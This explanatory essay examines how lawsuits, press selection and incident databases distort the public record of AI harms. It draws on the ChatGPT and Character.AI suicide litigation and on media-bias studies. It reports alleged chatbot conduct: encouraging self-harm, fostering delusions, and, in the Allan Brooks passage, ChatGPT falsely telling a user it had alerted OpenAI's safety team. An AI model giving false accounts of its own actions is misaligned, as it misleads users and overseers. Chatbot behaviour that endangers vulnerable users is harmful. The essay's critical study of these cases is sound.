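# How lawsuits and press selection distort the evidence on AI harms

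## How an AI harm becomes public evidence

Most of what the public knows about harm to people from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from lawsuits, news reports and incident databases, which are public catalogues of AI harms that editors or software compile mostly from news reports. Together, these sources make up the public record of AI harm. Selection, meaning any process that makes some harms more likely than others to enter this record, occurs at every step between an injury and a database entry. Lawyers, campaigners and companies then choose which parts of a case outsiders see.

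Anyone who wants to know how often AI hurts people ends up relying on court filings and the press, because governments collect little that could replace them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reporting duties in force in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law covers only the most serious events at a handful of frontier developers, and it doesn't require publication either. New York's law, due in 2027, is similar. As of May 2026, the researchers found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

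### From an event to an entry

Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. In October his family sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* both cover the case, which could have stopped at several points before reaching court. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

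Detection means that the harm happens and somebody is in a position to notice it. Deaths seldom escape notice, but other harms can. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

Next, someone has to attribute the harm to an AI system. The Habibs had thought of ChatGPT as harmless. The father told reporters that he suspected something was wrong as soon as he watched his son's last video, but the family heard nothing for three months while the Lebanese police examined the boy's devices. At this stage, attribution is a belief. Courts and scientists later split it into two questions, general causation (whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all) and specific causation (whether it did so in this case). No step in this process reliably removes harms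 that someone has mistakenly blamed on AI.

A record of what happened also has to survive. The family's lawyers could describe the boy's conversations with ChatGPT in detail because the conversations still existed. If he had deleted them, his parents might have had little more than a suspicion to bring to a lawyer.

Disclosure is the step at which the evidence reaches someone who will make it public. Habib eventually found his way to American attorneys, among them Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy and litigation group Tech Justice Law. They filed a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit and sets out the plaintiff's allegations, which are unproven at that point. Much of the evidence that could test a complaint comes out only in discovery, the later stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Publicity does not wait for it. Two days after the filing, Tech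 Justice Law (2026) issued a press release that put the Habib case first, described the boy as healthy with no history of mental health problems, and placed after him two living plaintiffs whom it said had suffered "AI-induced psychosis". (AI psychosis is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use.)

The databases apply the last two filters. An editor or a program has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

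A harm enters the public record only if it passes all six filters. Its recording probability, the chance that a harm of its kind ends up in the record, is therefore the product of its chances at each filter, counting only the harms that passed the earlier ones. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, one in 64 passes all six. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance at every filter and another has a 40% chance, 26% of the first kind and 0.4% of the second reach the record, so a twofold difference at each filter becomes a 64-fold difference in recording probability.

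The percentages are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that real biases "compound multiplicatively". This happens because the same features help a case pass one filter after another. They expect high inclusion for acute, dramatic, unmistakably AI-related harm to individual consumers who speak English, have resources and are willing to talk. Slow, diffuse harm to marginal or remote populations is at a disadvantage at every filter. The Habib case has most of the favoured features but differs in geography. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family is the first from the Middle East among the plaintiffs in 33 coordinated lawsuits.

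These filters also change as cases get publicity. A parent who reads about one lawsuit may reinterpret an old chat history, and a lawyer who has won attention for one case will hear from other potential clients. Drug-safety researchers know this problem from spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected side effects that someone chose to send to a regulator or manufacturer. They use the term "stimulated reporting" for a rise in reports that comes from publicity, warnings or lawsuits rather than from more harm.

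### What a count of cases contains

The funnel leads to a simple identity:

recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. It is the denominator of the harm rate. The harm rate is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a defined population over a defined time. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw incident count mixes how widely people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily anyone reports the result.

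Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot that causes two kinds of harm, one rare and shocking and the other common and easy to overlook.

| | Exposure | Harm rate | Harms that happen | Recording probability | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, shocking harm | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Common, quiet harm | 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

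The shocking harm is a thousand times rarer than the quiet one, but someone who knew only the recorded cases would conclude that it was three times as common. That conclusion is wrong by a factor of 3,000, which is the ratio between the two recording probabilities (30% divided by 0.01%). Collecting more cases in the same way would not help, since ten times as many of each would leave the ratio at three to one.

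Trends are open to the same error, though not equally. Better recording alone could raise the first row from 300 cases to at most 1,000, when every case would be on record. It could raise the second row from 100 to a million without anyone else being harmed. So the less completely a kind of harm has been recorded, the less a sudden surge in cases shows, by itself, that the harm is increasing.

The identity applies only to genuine harms that are each recorded once. Real collections also contain multiple records of the same event and allegations that may turn out to be false.

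### How the incident databases fill up

Most of the numbers that researchers quote come from two catalogues. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, its term for events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Both catalogues rely largely on news stories. They probably draw on many of the same stories but build their entries differently, so most of the sixfold difference in incidents is unlikely to reflect a difference in the amount of harm they cover.

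The AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Judging by their correspondence with the database, most of them send in articles about incidents that they happen to read, though some also run keyword alerts and searches. Which incidents reach the database therefore also depends on what these volunteers read.

Human editors then classify each submission using the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors apply a but-for test, using the published sources to judge whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. The database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so the guide requires words such as "allegedly" in titles. A chatbot's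 wrong answer that nobody relied on usually falls outside the definition.

The guide has a many-to-one rule to avoid duplicates. A second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response goes into the existing incident's file instead of a new one. However, editors may keep one entry for a whole campaign, such as a run of related scams, alongside separate entries for particular events within it, where both are useful. This exception is sensible for looking up incidents but makes counting them awkward.

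The OECD monitor relies on a news intelligence platform that groups articles about the same event into clusters, and on language models that sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The process uses a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event may be counted as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. A death is often covered when it is first reported, again months later when a lawsuit is filed, and later still in a magazine feature, and each round of coverage can become a new entry. The software also lets in what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern or a possible danger with no single event behind them.

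They saw the scale of this while studying conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it (they estimate the number of such conversations separately). Matching US entries in the monitor rose nearly tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Even the cleaned figure is probably too low. In November 2025 plaintiffs' lawyers filed a petition in California that listed five people who had died that year after using ChatGPT, all of them the subject of public lawsuits. Some cases were probably missed because articles about several suits at once look like composite stories, so a researcher who removes composite stories would remove these articles too. If so, the monitor had too many entries for that year and still missed some cases.

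AIID entries were hard to count because they did not all describe the same kind of thing. Twelve entries matched for 2025. Six were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers, and three were composites. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind the twelve entries, and its estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025. The count for 2025 could therefore be six, twelve or as many as 110,025, depending on whether it covers entries about individuals, all matching entries or estimated harms.

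Mengesha and colleagues still consider a database a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for broad categories, but the lower bound is less reliable for narrow ones, where a few repeated or mistaken allegations can make up most of the count.

### The chatbot lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

The litigation over chatbots began in October 2024, when the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law (then the Tech Justice Law Project) filed a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, along with its two founders and Google. The lawyers describe it as the first such suit against an AI company in the United States. By November 2025 the two firms had six cases pending against Character.AI. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits over teenagers'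 suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite, but a settlement does not establish whether the allegations are true.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, over the death of their sixteen-year-old son Adam. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), Adam had talked with ChatGPT for months; what the chat logs show is in dispute. Seven more suits were filed on 6 November 2025, four over deaths and three by living plaintiffs who said that ChatGPT had driven them into delusions. The same two firms brought all seven. A chart of lawsuits by date would show a spike that November, but the spike would reflect when the lawyers were ready to file.

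The lawyers then asked for coordination, a procedure under which one California judge manages similar cases from different courts. In their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they wrote that all eight cases concerned the same version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and harms from April 2025 onwards, and that they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants". The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, published the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and cautioned that it is "a partisan presentation". The petition is still useful for studying selection because it mentions potential claimants beyond the eight cases. Outsiders do not see how the people named in a complaint are chosen from those who contact a law firm.

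On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the cases, by then twelve, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, had opposed it. The order also paused the cases and barred new discovery motions until a coordination judge took over, which delayed the stage at which internal company data might come out.

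The coordinated group has grown since. In July, Swift reported about two dozen suits and said plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal counted 33 by 1 December. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides, and Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI. Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a steering committee of six to run the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

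Other suits run outside the coordinated group, and several of them show why a tally of lawsuits is a poor tally of events:

- After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, families filed seven suits in federal court, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account and failed to tell the authorities. More suits came in September. OpenAI disputes the new claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).
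- One murder-suicide led to two suits, one in state and one in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to drop the second because of the first, and he refused, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- A woman in Florida sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers the motion).
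- In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for cutting down the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

State governments also began suing OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share the same counsel and long identical passages, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. Suits like these can be filed without anyone new having been harmed.

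Private plaintiffs filed again in the same week, bringing a proposed class action over children's data in federal court on 13 October and others, including the Habib suit, on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix count four individual suits from Tech Justice Law and its partners that day, but Tech Justice Law announced three in its press release. Small discrepancies like this are common in the chronology, and anyone compiling a total has to resolve them one by one.

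None of these numbers is a finding about harm. The coordination order and the federal judge's refusal to drop the murder-suicide case dealt with where and how lawsuits proceed, and neither decided whether ChatGPT injured anyone. The two sides in the coordinated cases still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict standards of product liability law. Swift reported in July that the litigation could take years.

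Dividing the number of suits by the number of users does not give a rate of harm either. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited OpenAI's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Thirty-three suits among 700 million users is a tiny fraction, but it would be the same fraction whether most serious cases had led to suits or only one in ten thousand had.

### Four views of the record

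People disagree about how accurately this record reflects AI harms. Some think it exaggerates harm, because lawyers and journalists bring forward the most shocking cases and the public takes them for typical. Others think it undercounts harm, because most injured people never connect their injury with an AI system, or never tell anyone who would publish it. The record may also misrepresent which kinds of harm are common, because deaths and delusions get more attention than less dramatic injuries that affect far more people. Some also argue that it reveals what would otherwise stay hidden, since a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no journalist or researcher could obtain.

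These views are compatible. In the invented example above, the record undercounts both harms and ranks them in the wrong order. A single lawsuit can reveal a company's internal warnings without reliably showing how many of its users are in the plaintiff's position.

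## The view that the record exaggerates how common the harms are

People who think the record exaggerates how common AI harms are start from an imbalance in news coverage. Someone who follows the news about chatbots will have read about several teenagers who killed themselves, a murder-suicide, and adults who lost touch with reality, but almost nothing about the far larger number of conversations in which people got help with ordinary tasks such as finding a recipe or tidying a spreadsheet.

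Readers who hear mostly about deaths may wrongly conclude that a chatbot's victims usually die. They may also wrongly conclude from the number of cases they hear about that a large share of users are harmed. Research on news selection gives good reason to expect the first mistake. The evidence for the second is weaker, because that mistake depends on what readers infer from the stories as well as on which stories reach them.

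### Who makes the argument about AI

Hudon and colleagues (2026), medical researchers in Quebec, state this view most clearly. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, they collected news stories about people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. They write that coverage "tends to privilege tragic or legally contested incidents", so suicides and hospital admissions become more visible than less dramatic experiences. They think lawsuits strengthen this effect, because a complaint gives a journalist a ready-made story, with named people and chat transcripts to quote. They still think the stories are consistent enough to point to "a credible risk that merits attention".

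The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He saw "some high-profile anecdotes, but still many unanswered questions", including whether chatbots were driving people mad or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already". He surveyed his readers about people close to them and estimated a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 people a year, depending on the definition.

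He also sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly enough. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had picked up odd ideas but was otherwise mostly normal. Only six people had become fully psychotic with no known risk factors, so the most alarming kind of case was the least common in his sample. But these are second-hand accounts from blog readers, and "no known risk factors" means only that the reader didn't mention any.

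OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its own defence. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, by the legal scholar Clay Calvert for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the company as saying that conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are "extremely rare". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and a very small share of several hundred million users can still be a lot of people.

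Calvert (2026) expects more lawsuits, partly because law firms are setting up practice areas for AI suicide cases, but he does not claim that the lawsuits exaggerate anything. In its advertisement, one firm accuses chatbots of ignoring suicide threats and invites anyone who has suffered harm to get in touch. That wording would probably attract bereaved parents more than people who had lost a month's sleep to a chatbot.

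### Deaths and newspapers

Researchers have studied news selection most thoroughly with causes of death, because official statistics give the true frequencies. In the classic study, from 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper stories with mortality figures. According to a passage quoted in the online essay *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The passage also has diseases killing almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, which cannot be right, because fewer than two million Americans died each year in the mid-1970s, about 20,000 of them by homicide. The true ratio was below 100, which still leaves a very large mismatch between coverage and deaths.

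*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), a companion study by Lichtenstein, Slovic, Combs and colleagues, counted the deaths from 41 causes reported in 184 days of the Eugene Register-Guard, a daily newspaper in Oregon. The newspaper reported 278 homicide deaths, 111 deaths from all diseases combined, and 29 suicides. Suicide was more common than homicide nationally, but homicide got 15 times as much space. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, while tornadoes ranked eighth.

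Suicide was one of the neglected causes, yet it dominates the chatbot stories. An ordinary suicide was seldom news in Oregon in 1975, but a suicide that comes with months of chat transcripts and a famous company to hold responsible is a different kind of story. If that is why editors run it, a suicide linked to a chatbot is much more likely to be recorded than other suicides, and the coverage is poor evidence of what share of all suicides such cases make up.

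Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu repeated the comparison with American data for 2023 in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). They took the 12 leading causes of death, added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, and searched the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website for articles mentioning each. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets, despite their different politics.

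The terrorism figure needs some care because it compares worldwide coverage with American deaths. Acisu (2025) explains in a methods note that the team counted any article with several mentions of a cause of death, including articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, then divided this coverage by the 16 terrorism deaths in the United States. The homicide search also used broad words such as "killing" and "shooting", which can appear in war reporting. The low figures for heart disease and cancer do not have this problem, since the team counted stories about prevention and treatment as well as deaths. The overall pattern held when Acisu ran the same searches on more than 200 American news sources.

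These studies make it very hard to defend using news coverage to estimate how common a harm is. However, they concern the relative attention that different dangers receive. A newspaper can give homicide 43 times its proportional share of coverage and still leave most individual homicides unreported. Similarly, chatbot deaths could take up far too much of the coverage of AI while many of them go unnoticed.

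### How the press reports lawsuits

Lawsuits make up so much of the AI record that research on court reporting is an even closer comparison. Bailis and MacCoun (1996), in *Estimating Liability Risks With the Media as Your Guide*, analysed 249 articles about injury lawsuits from Time, Newsweek, Fortune, Forbes and Business Week, published between 1980 and 1990. They asked what a person would believe about such lawsuits if these magazines were their only source, and compared the answer with court data. MacCoun (2005) reprints the main figures in *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts*:

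| | Magazine articles, 1980–1990 | 75 state courts, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials won by the plaintiff | 85% | 50% |
| Mean award | $5.9 million | $408,000 |
| Median award | $1.75 million | $51,000 |

The median award in the magazines was about 34 times the real one. (MacCoun calls this "three orders of magnitude", which would be a thousandfold.) Some of the gap comes from the magazines' choice of cases. Product liability made up 49% of their coverage and 4% of actual filings, while car accidents made up 2% of coverage and 60% of filings. Product cases lead to larger awards, but the magazine median was still nearly seven times the state-court median for product cases, which was $260,000. Plaintiffs also won only 40% of those product trials, so allowing for the type of case widens the gap between the magazines' win rate and the real one.

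Bailis and MacCoun started with articles, so they could not tell which features of a case had attracted reporters. For *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999), Garber and Bower instead started with 351 verdicts from 1983 to 1996 in injury lawsuits against car manufacturers, then searched dozens of newspapers for articles published within about a week of each verdict.

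Newspapers covered only nine of the 259 verdicts for the manufacturer in these trials, compared with 38 of the 92 for plaintiffs. Punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant, made coverage more likely whatever their size, and newspapers covered 10 of the 16 verdicts that included them. Among plaintiffs' wins, larger awards also drew more coverage, and the nature of the injuries and the vehicle's recall history affected coverage as well.

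Plaintiffs won 26% of the trials in the sample, but 81% of those reported in newspapers. The 26% is a poor estimate of how often plaintiffs win, because Garber and Bower found most of their cases in a specialist newsletter that relied on lawyers to send in results, and defence lawyers had more reason to do so. They derive a win rate of 37% from a separate set of California verdicts. If plaintiffs won at that rate and newspapers chose which verdicts to cover in the same way, 87% of the reported verdicts would be wins for the plaintiff, which is close to the 85% in the magazines.

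By 2005, MacCoun had come to doubt that somebody's agenda explained all this. Other researchers had found the same pattern in coverage of airbags and employment discrimination, and he thought a simpler explanation was enough. A few awards are enormous, most are modest, and people notice extremes. He also pointed out that the distortion probably encourages lawsuits, since people who overestimate their chances have more reason to sue. That would hurt the companies that critics often accuse of promoting the distortion.

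The coordinated ChatGPT cases are a long way from trial, so for now reporters mostly cover the filing of complaints. At that stage the public hears the plaintiff's account in detail and the defendant's in a sentence or two. Some of these plaintiffs may later lose or drop their cases, and Garber and Bower's results suggest that those endings will get far less attention than the filings did. Reporters would surely cover the first jury verdict in favour of a chatbot company, but they might stop covering such verdicts after the first several.

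### Seventy-one articles about chatbots

Hudon and colleagues provide the most direct study of how the press covers psychiatric harm from chatbots. They searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "AI companion" combined with "suicide", "psychosis", "delusion" or "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results of each search. Of 214 articles, 71 met their criteria. Each described a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they were using a chatbot, and together the articles covered 36 separate cases. Two coders recorded what each article said, without checking whether it was true.

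The search allowed for articles from November 2022 onwards, when ChatGPT came out, but all 71 articles date from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. That period began three weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI, and it included the seven suits of 6 November and the news that Character.AI would settle. The coders classified 45 of the articles for legal action, and 42 of those mentioned lawsuits. The other 26 articles have no entry for this question, but even if none of them mentioned a lawsuit, the share would be 59% of all 71.

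The coders recorded an outcome for 61 articles:

| Outcome described | Articles |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 |
| Psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 |
| Other harm | 7 |
| Death from another cause | 3 |
| Suicide attempt | 2 |
| Self-harm | 1 |
| Hospitalisation, then suicide | 1 |

Part of this severity comes from the search terms, because a search for "suicide" and "psychosis" will not find a user who lost money on bad advice. But the terms cannot explain why there were 35 articles about suicide deaths and only two about suicide attempts, since "suicide" would find both. In the general population, attempts outnumber deaths many times over. Unless chatbots produce deaths without attempts, journalists are hearing about deaths, or choosing to cover them, at a far higher rate than attempts. This is the best evidence in the review that the worst outcomes displace the others in press coverage.

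The articles also gave readers little help in judging what the chatbot had contributed. Only four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. In 38, the coders could not tell whether the person had a history of mental illness. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles coded for evidence, and police or medical records in one. Reporters were fairly careful with their verbs, using "alleged" in 33 of 61 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five. The headlines were less restrained. The coders classed 29 of the 71 as alarmist and another eight as moral panic. Of the 60 articles coded for the company's response, four reported a denial or dispute. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of 60 articles.

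All of these percentages count articles. The review's abstract wrongly calls the 61 entries "cases", when there were only 36 cases. Suppose ten newspapers report the same suicide, and ten other people go to hospital and get one article each. Half of the articles are then about a suicide, but only one of the 11 people died. The review's percentages are skewed in the same way wherever one case drew many reporters. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, and a handful of heavily covered teenagers could account for most of them. Hudon and colleagues gave each case an identifier and published their full dataset, so a count by case is possible. Until someone makes one, the 57% figure for suicide deaths is a poor measure of what happened to the 36 people, though it fairly reflects what readers saw.

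Hudon and colleagues state that they have no denominator and cannot estimate how often such crises occur, yet they call the events "rare but severe" several times. Their data support "severe", at least for the cases that reached the press, but a collection of news articles cannot show that the events are rare.

Press attention also moves from one AI harm to another. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), by three students at George Washington University, groups the news reports in the AI Incident Database by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Reports about robots then declined while reports about cars kept growing, and reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. The students attribute the drop in robot stories to journalists turning to other subjects. That is plausible, but they had no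 separate count of robot accidents, so they could not rule out that there were fewer accidents to report.

### Do readers take the cases for the rule?

The claim that the record exaggerates harm also assumes that readers judge how common a harm is from the cases they have read about. Communication researchers test this assumption with exemplification experiments, named after exemplars, the individual cases that journalists use to illustrate a trend.

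In a typical experiment, every participant reads a report with the same statistics, and researchers vary only the people described in it. In an experiment on chatbots, all participants might read that one heavy user in 1,000 develops a serious problem. One group would then read about three users who came to harm, and the other about one who did and two who did not. Participants would then estimate how common the problem is. If they relied on the statistic, both groups would give the same answer. Dolf Zillmann, the psychologist most closely associated with this research, and others who ran such experiments generally found that estimates depended more on the cases than on the statistics. If the same holds for reporting on AI, a sentence about how rare a harm is would not undo the effect of three vivid stories.

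Lichtenstein and colleagues tried a different remedy, which was to warn people about the bias. They gave students 31 pairs of causes of death, most of which earlier participants had badly misjudged, and asked which cause in each pair was more common, and by how much. Thirty of the students first read that people overestimate dangers that are easy to imagine or get a lot of publicity, and were asked to avoid this. They did not get more answers right than the 22 students who got no warning. This suggests that telling people about media bias is not enough to correct their estimates, perhaps because they don't know how large a correction to make. The experiment does not show that people ignore statistics, because the students never saw the true figures.

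That study's wider finding, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones, became a textbook example of how news coverage warps judgment, but it has held up less well than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for later studies that measured both news coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. He found two, one German and one Swiss, and reanalysed them with the original American data. Dramatic causes got more than their share of media attention in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the American data. Across the three datasets, Pachur found moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates.

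The number of people each participant personally knew who had died of each cause did predict the estimates. Pachur concludes that people can discount what they know only from the media. "We are not helpless in the face of distortions in reporting," he said in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2024).

This is the most serious problem for the view that the record exaggerates harm, because it breaks the link between distorted coverage and distorted belief. Still, the samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and the causes of death were mostly familiar ones. Adults have usually known people who died of cancer, heart disease or a car crash, but personal acquaintance is much less informative about a new and uncommon harm. Someone who knows 150 people well, none of whom has had a chatbot-related crisis, has learned very little about whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in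 a million. That person might rely on the news and overestimate the danger, or might conclude that such crises never happen. A direct test would ask people how common they think chatbot harm is and compare their answers with a measured rate.

### The case for reporting rare harms

Journalists can fairly answer the charge of distortion by saying that they never aimed to cover events in proportion to how often they happen. Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu accept this, and would like coverage to be less skewed but not to match the death statistics exactly. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a newspaper that led with it each morning would soon lose readers. Some attention to uncommon deaths can also help people directly. An article in Nieman Lab (2019) defended some imbalance between what people die from and what they read about, noting that a person with suicidal thoughts who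 looks for information online may find help.

Severity and scale also justify covering rare harms. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in a million each year, a product with 700 million users would contribute to 700 deaths a year. Almost no user would ever encounter such a case, but the deaths would still deserve front-page coverage, especially if the company could prevent some of them by changing the product. Similarly, a car defect that kills a few dozen people among millions of drivers is a good reason for a recall. Editors who run a story about one death are judging its importance, so readers who take it as evidence that such deaths are common are misreading it.

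That defends the coverage, but it also supports the sceptics' main point. If editors choose stories because they are unusual and serious, we cannot judge from the number of stories how common the events are.

The same reasoning applies to good news about AI. Journalists would presumably rather write about a patient whose rare disease a chatbot identified than about the thousands who got an adequate explanation of their blood test, so stories of benefit are probably no more typical than stories of harm. Some benefits produce no story. Hudon and colleagues cite a review of trials in which mental health chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term, but a person who felt somewhat less anxious after a few weeks has no complaint to file and little to tell a reporter. Someone whom a chatbot conversation kept from attempting suicide may never tell anyone.

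## The view that the record shows only a small part of the harm

Some of the best-known chatbot cases nearly stayed private. In 2023 fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer quit his school basketball team, his grades fell, and his family found him a tutor and a therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot only after he killed himself in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Garcia is a lawyer, and the suit she filed that October began the chatbot litigation.

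Seventeen-year-old Amaurie Lacey had deleted most of his ChatGPT conversations by the time he died in June 2025. His family's case relies on an exchange in one of the few he left, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's press release on the seven lawsuits filed that November (2025). Allan Brooks, one of the living plaintiffs, asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI's safety team that it had misled him. ChatGPT said it had told them, though it had no way to do so, and Brooks's first emails to the company got an automated reply. If he had given up then, nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of his case.

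These are plaintiffs' accounts, and they don't show how many similar cases never reached a lawyer. But they make it easy to believe there are many, and some people who work with incident data do. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call the AI Incident Database a "known floor" on the true number of incidents. They describe two opposing biases. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. Overall, they "suspect underreporting heavily dominates".

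That is a suspicion, and they offer no measurement behind it. They do give reasons. Companies that use AI have their reputations to protect, so they keep quiet about failures. AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong work while appearing to run normally. Many legal cases end in private settlements. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though the long list of co-authors also includes Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the incident database's editorial guide. (Not every co-author endorses every claim.)

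Trout and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025, incidents involving generative AI in the database roughly doubled, while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. They take this and similar comparisons as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. But the ratio of incidents to spending would also fall if AI stayed exactly as reliable and a shrinking share of its failures reached the press. One of their comparisons doesn't depend on journalists or lawyers. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's count of content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so that ratio hardly moved. This comparison can't settle whether AI is becoming more reliable, because it covers a single year and a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

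Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The companies that build and use AI systems know most about how those systems fail, but they contribute little to the database. Of the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim examined, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, eight had reporting systems that went beyond databases of this kind.

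### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law were studying legal claims that are never made long before AI. The standard account, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), divides the path from an injury to a legal dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming.

Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Felstiner and his co-authors ask readers to imagine people who live downwind of a nuclear test site. Some have cancer caused by the radiation, and some of those don't yet know they are ill. They also give the real example of asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and could not seek compensation until they began to think of this as a disease.

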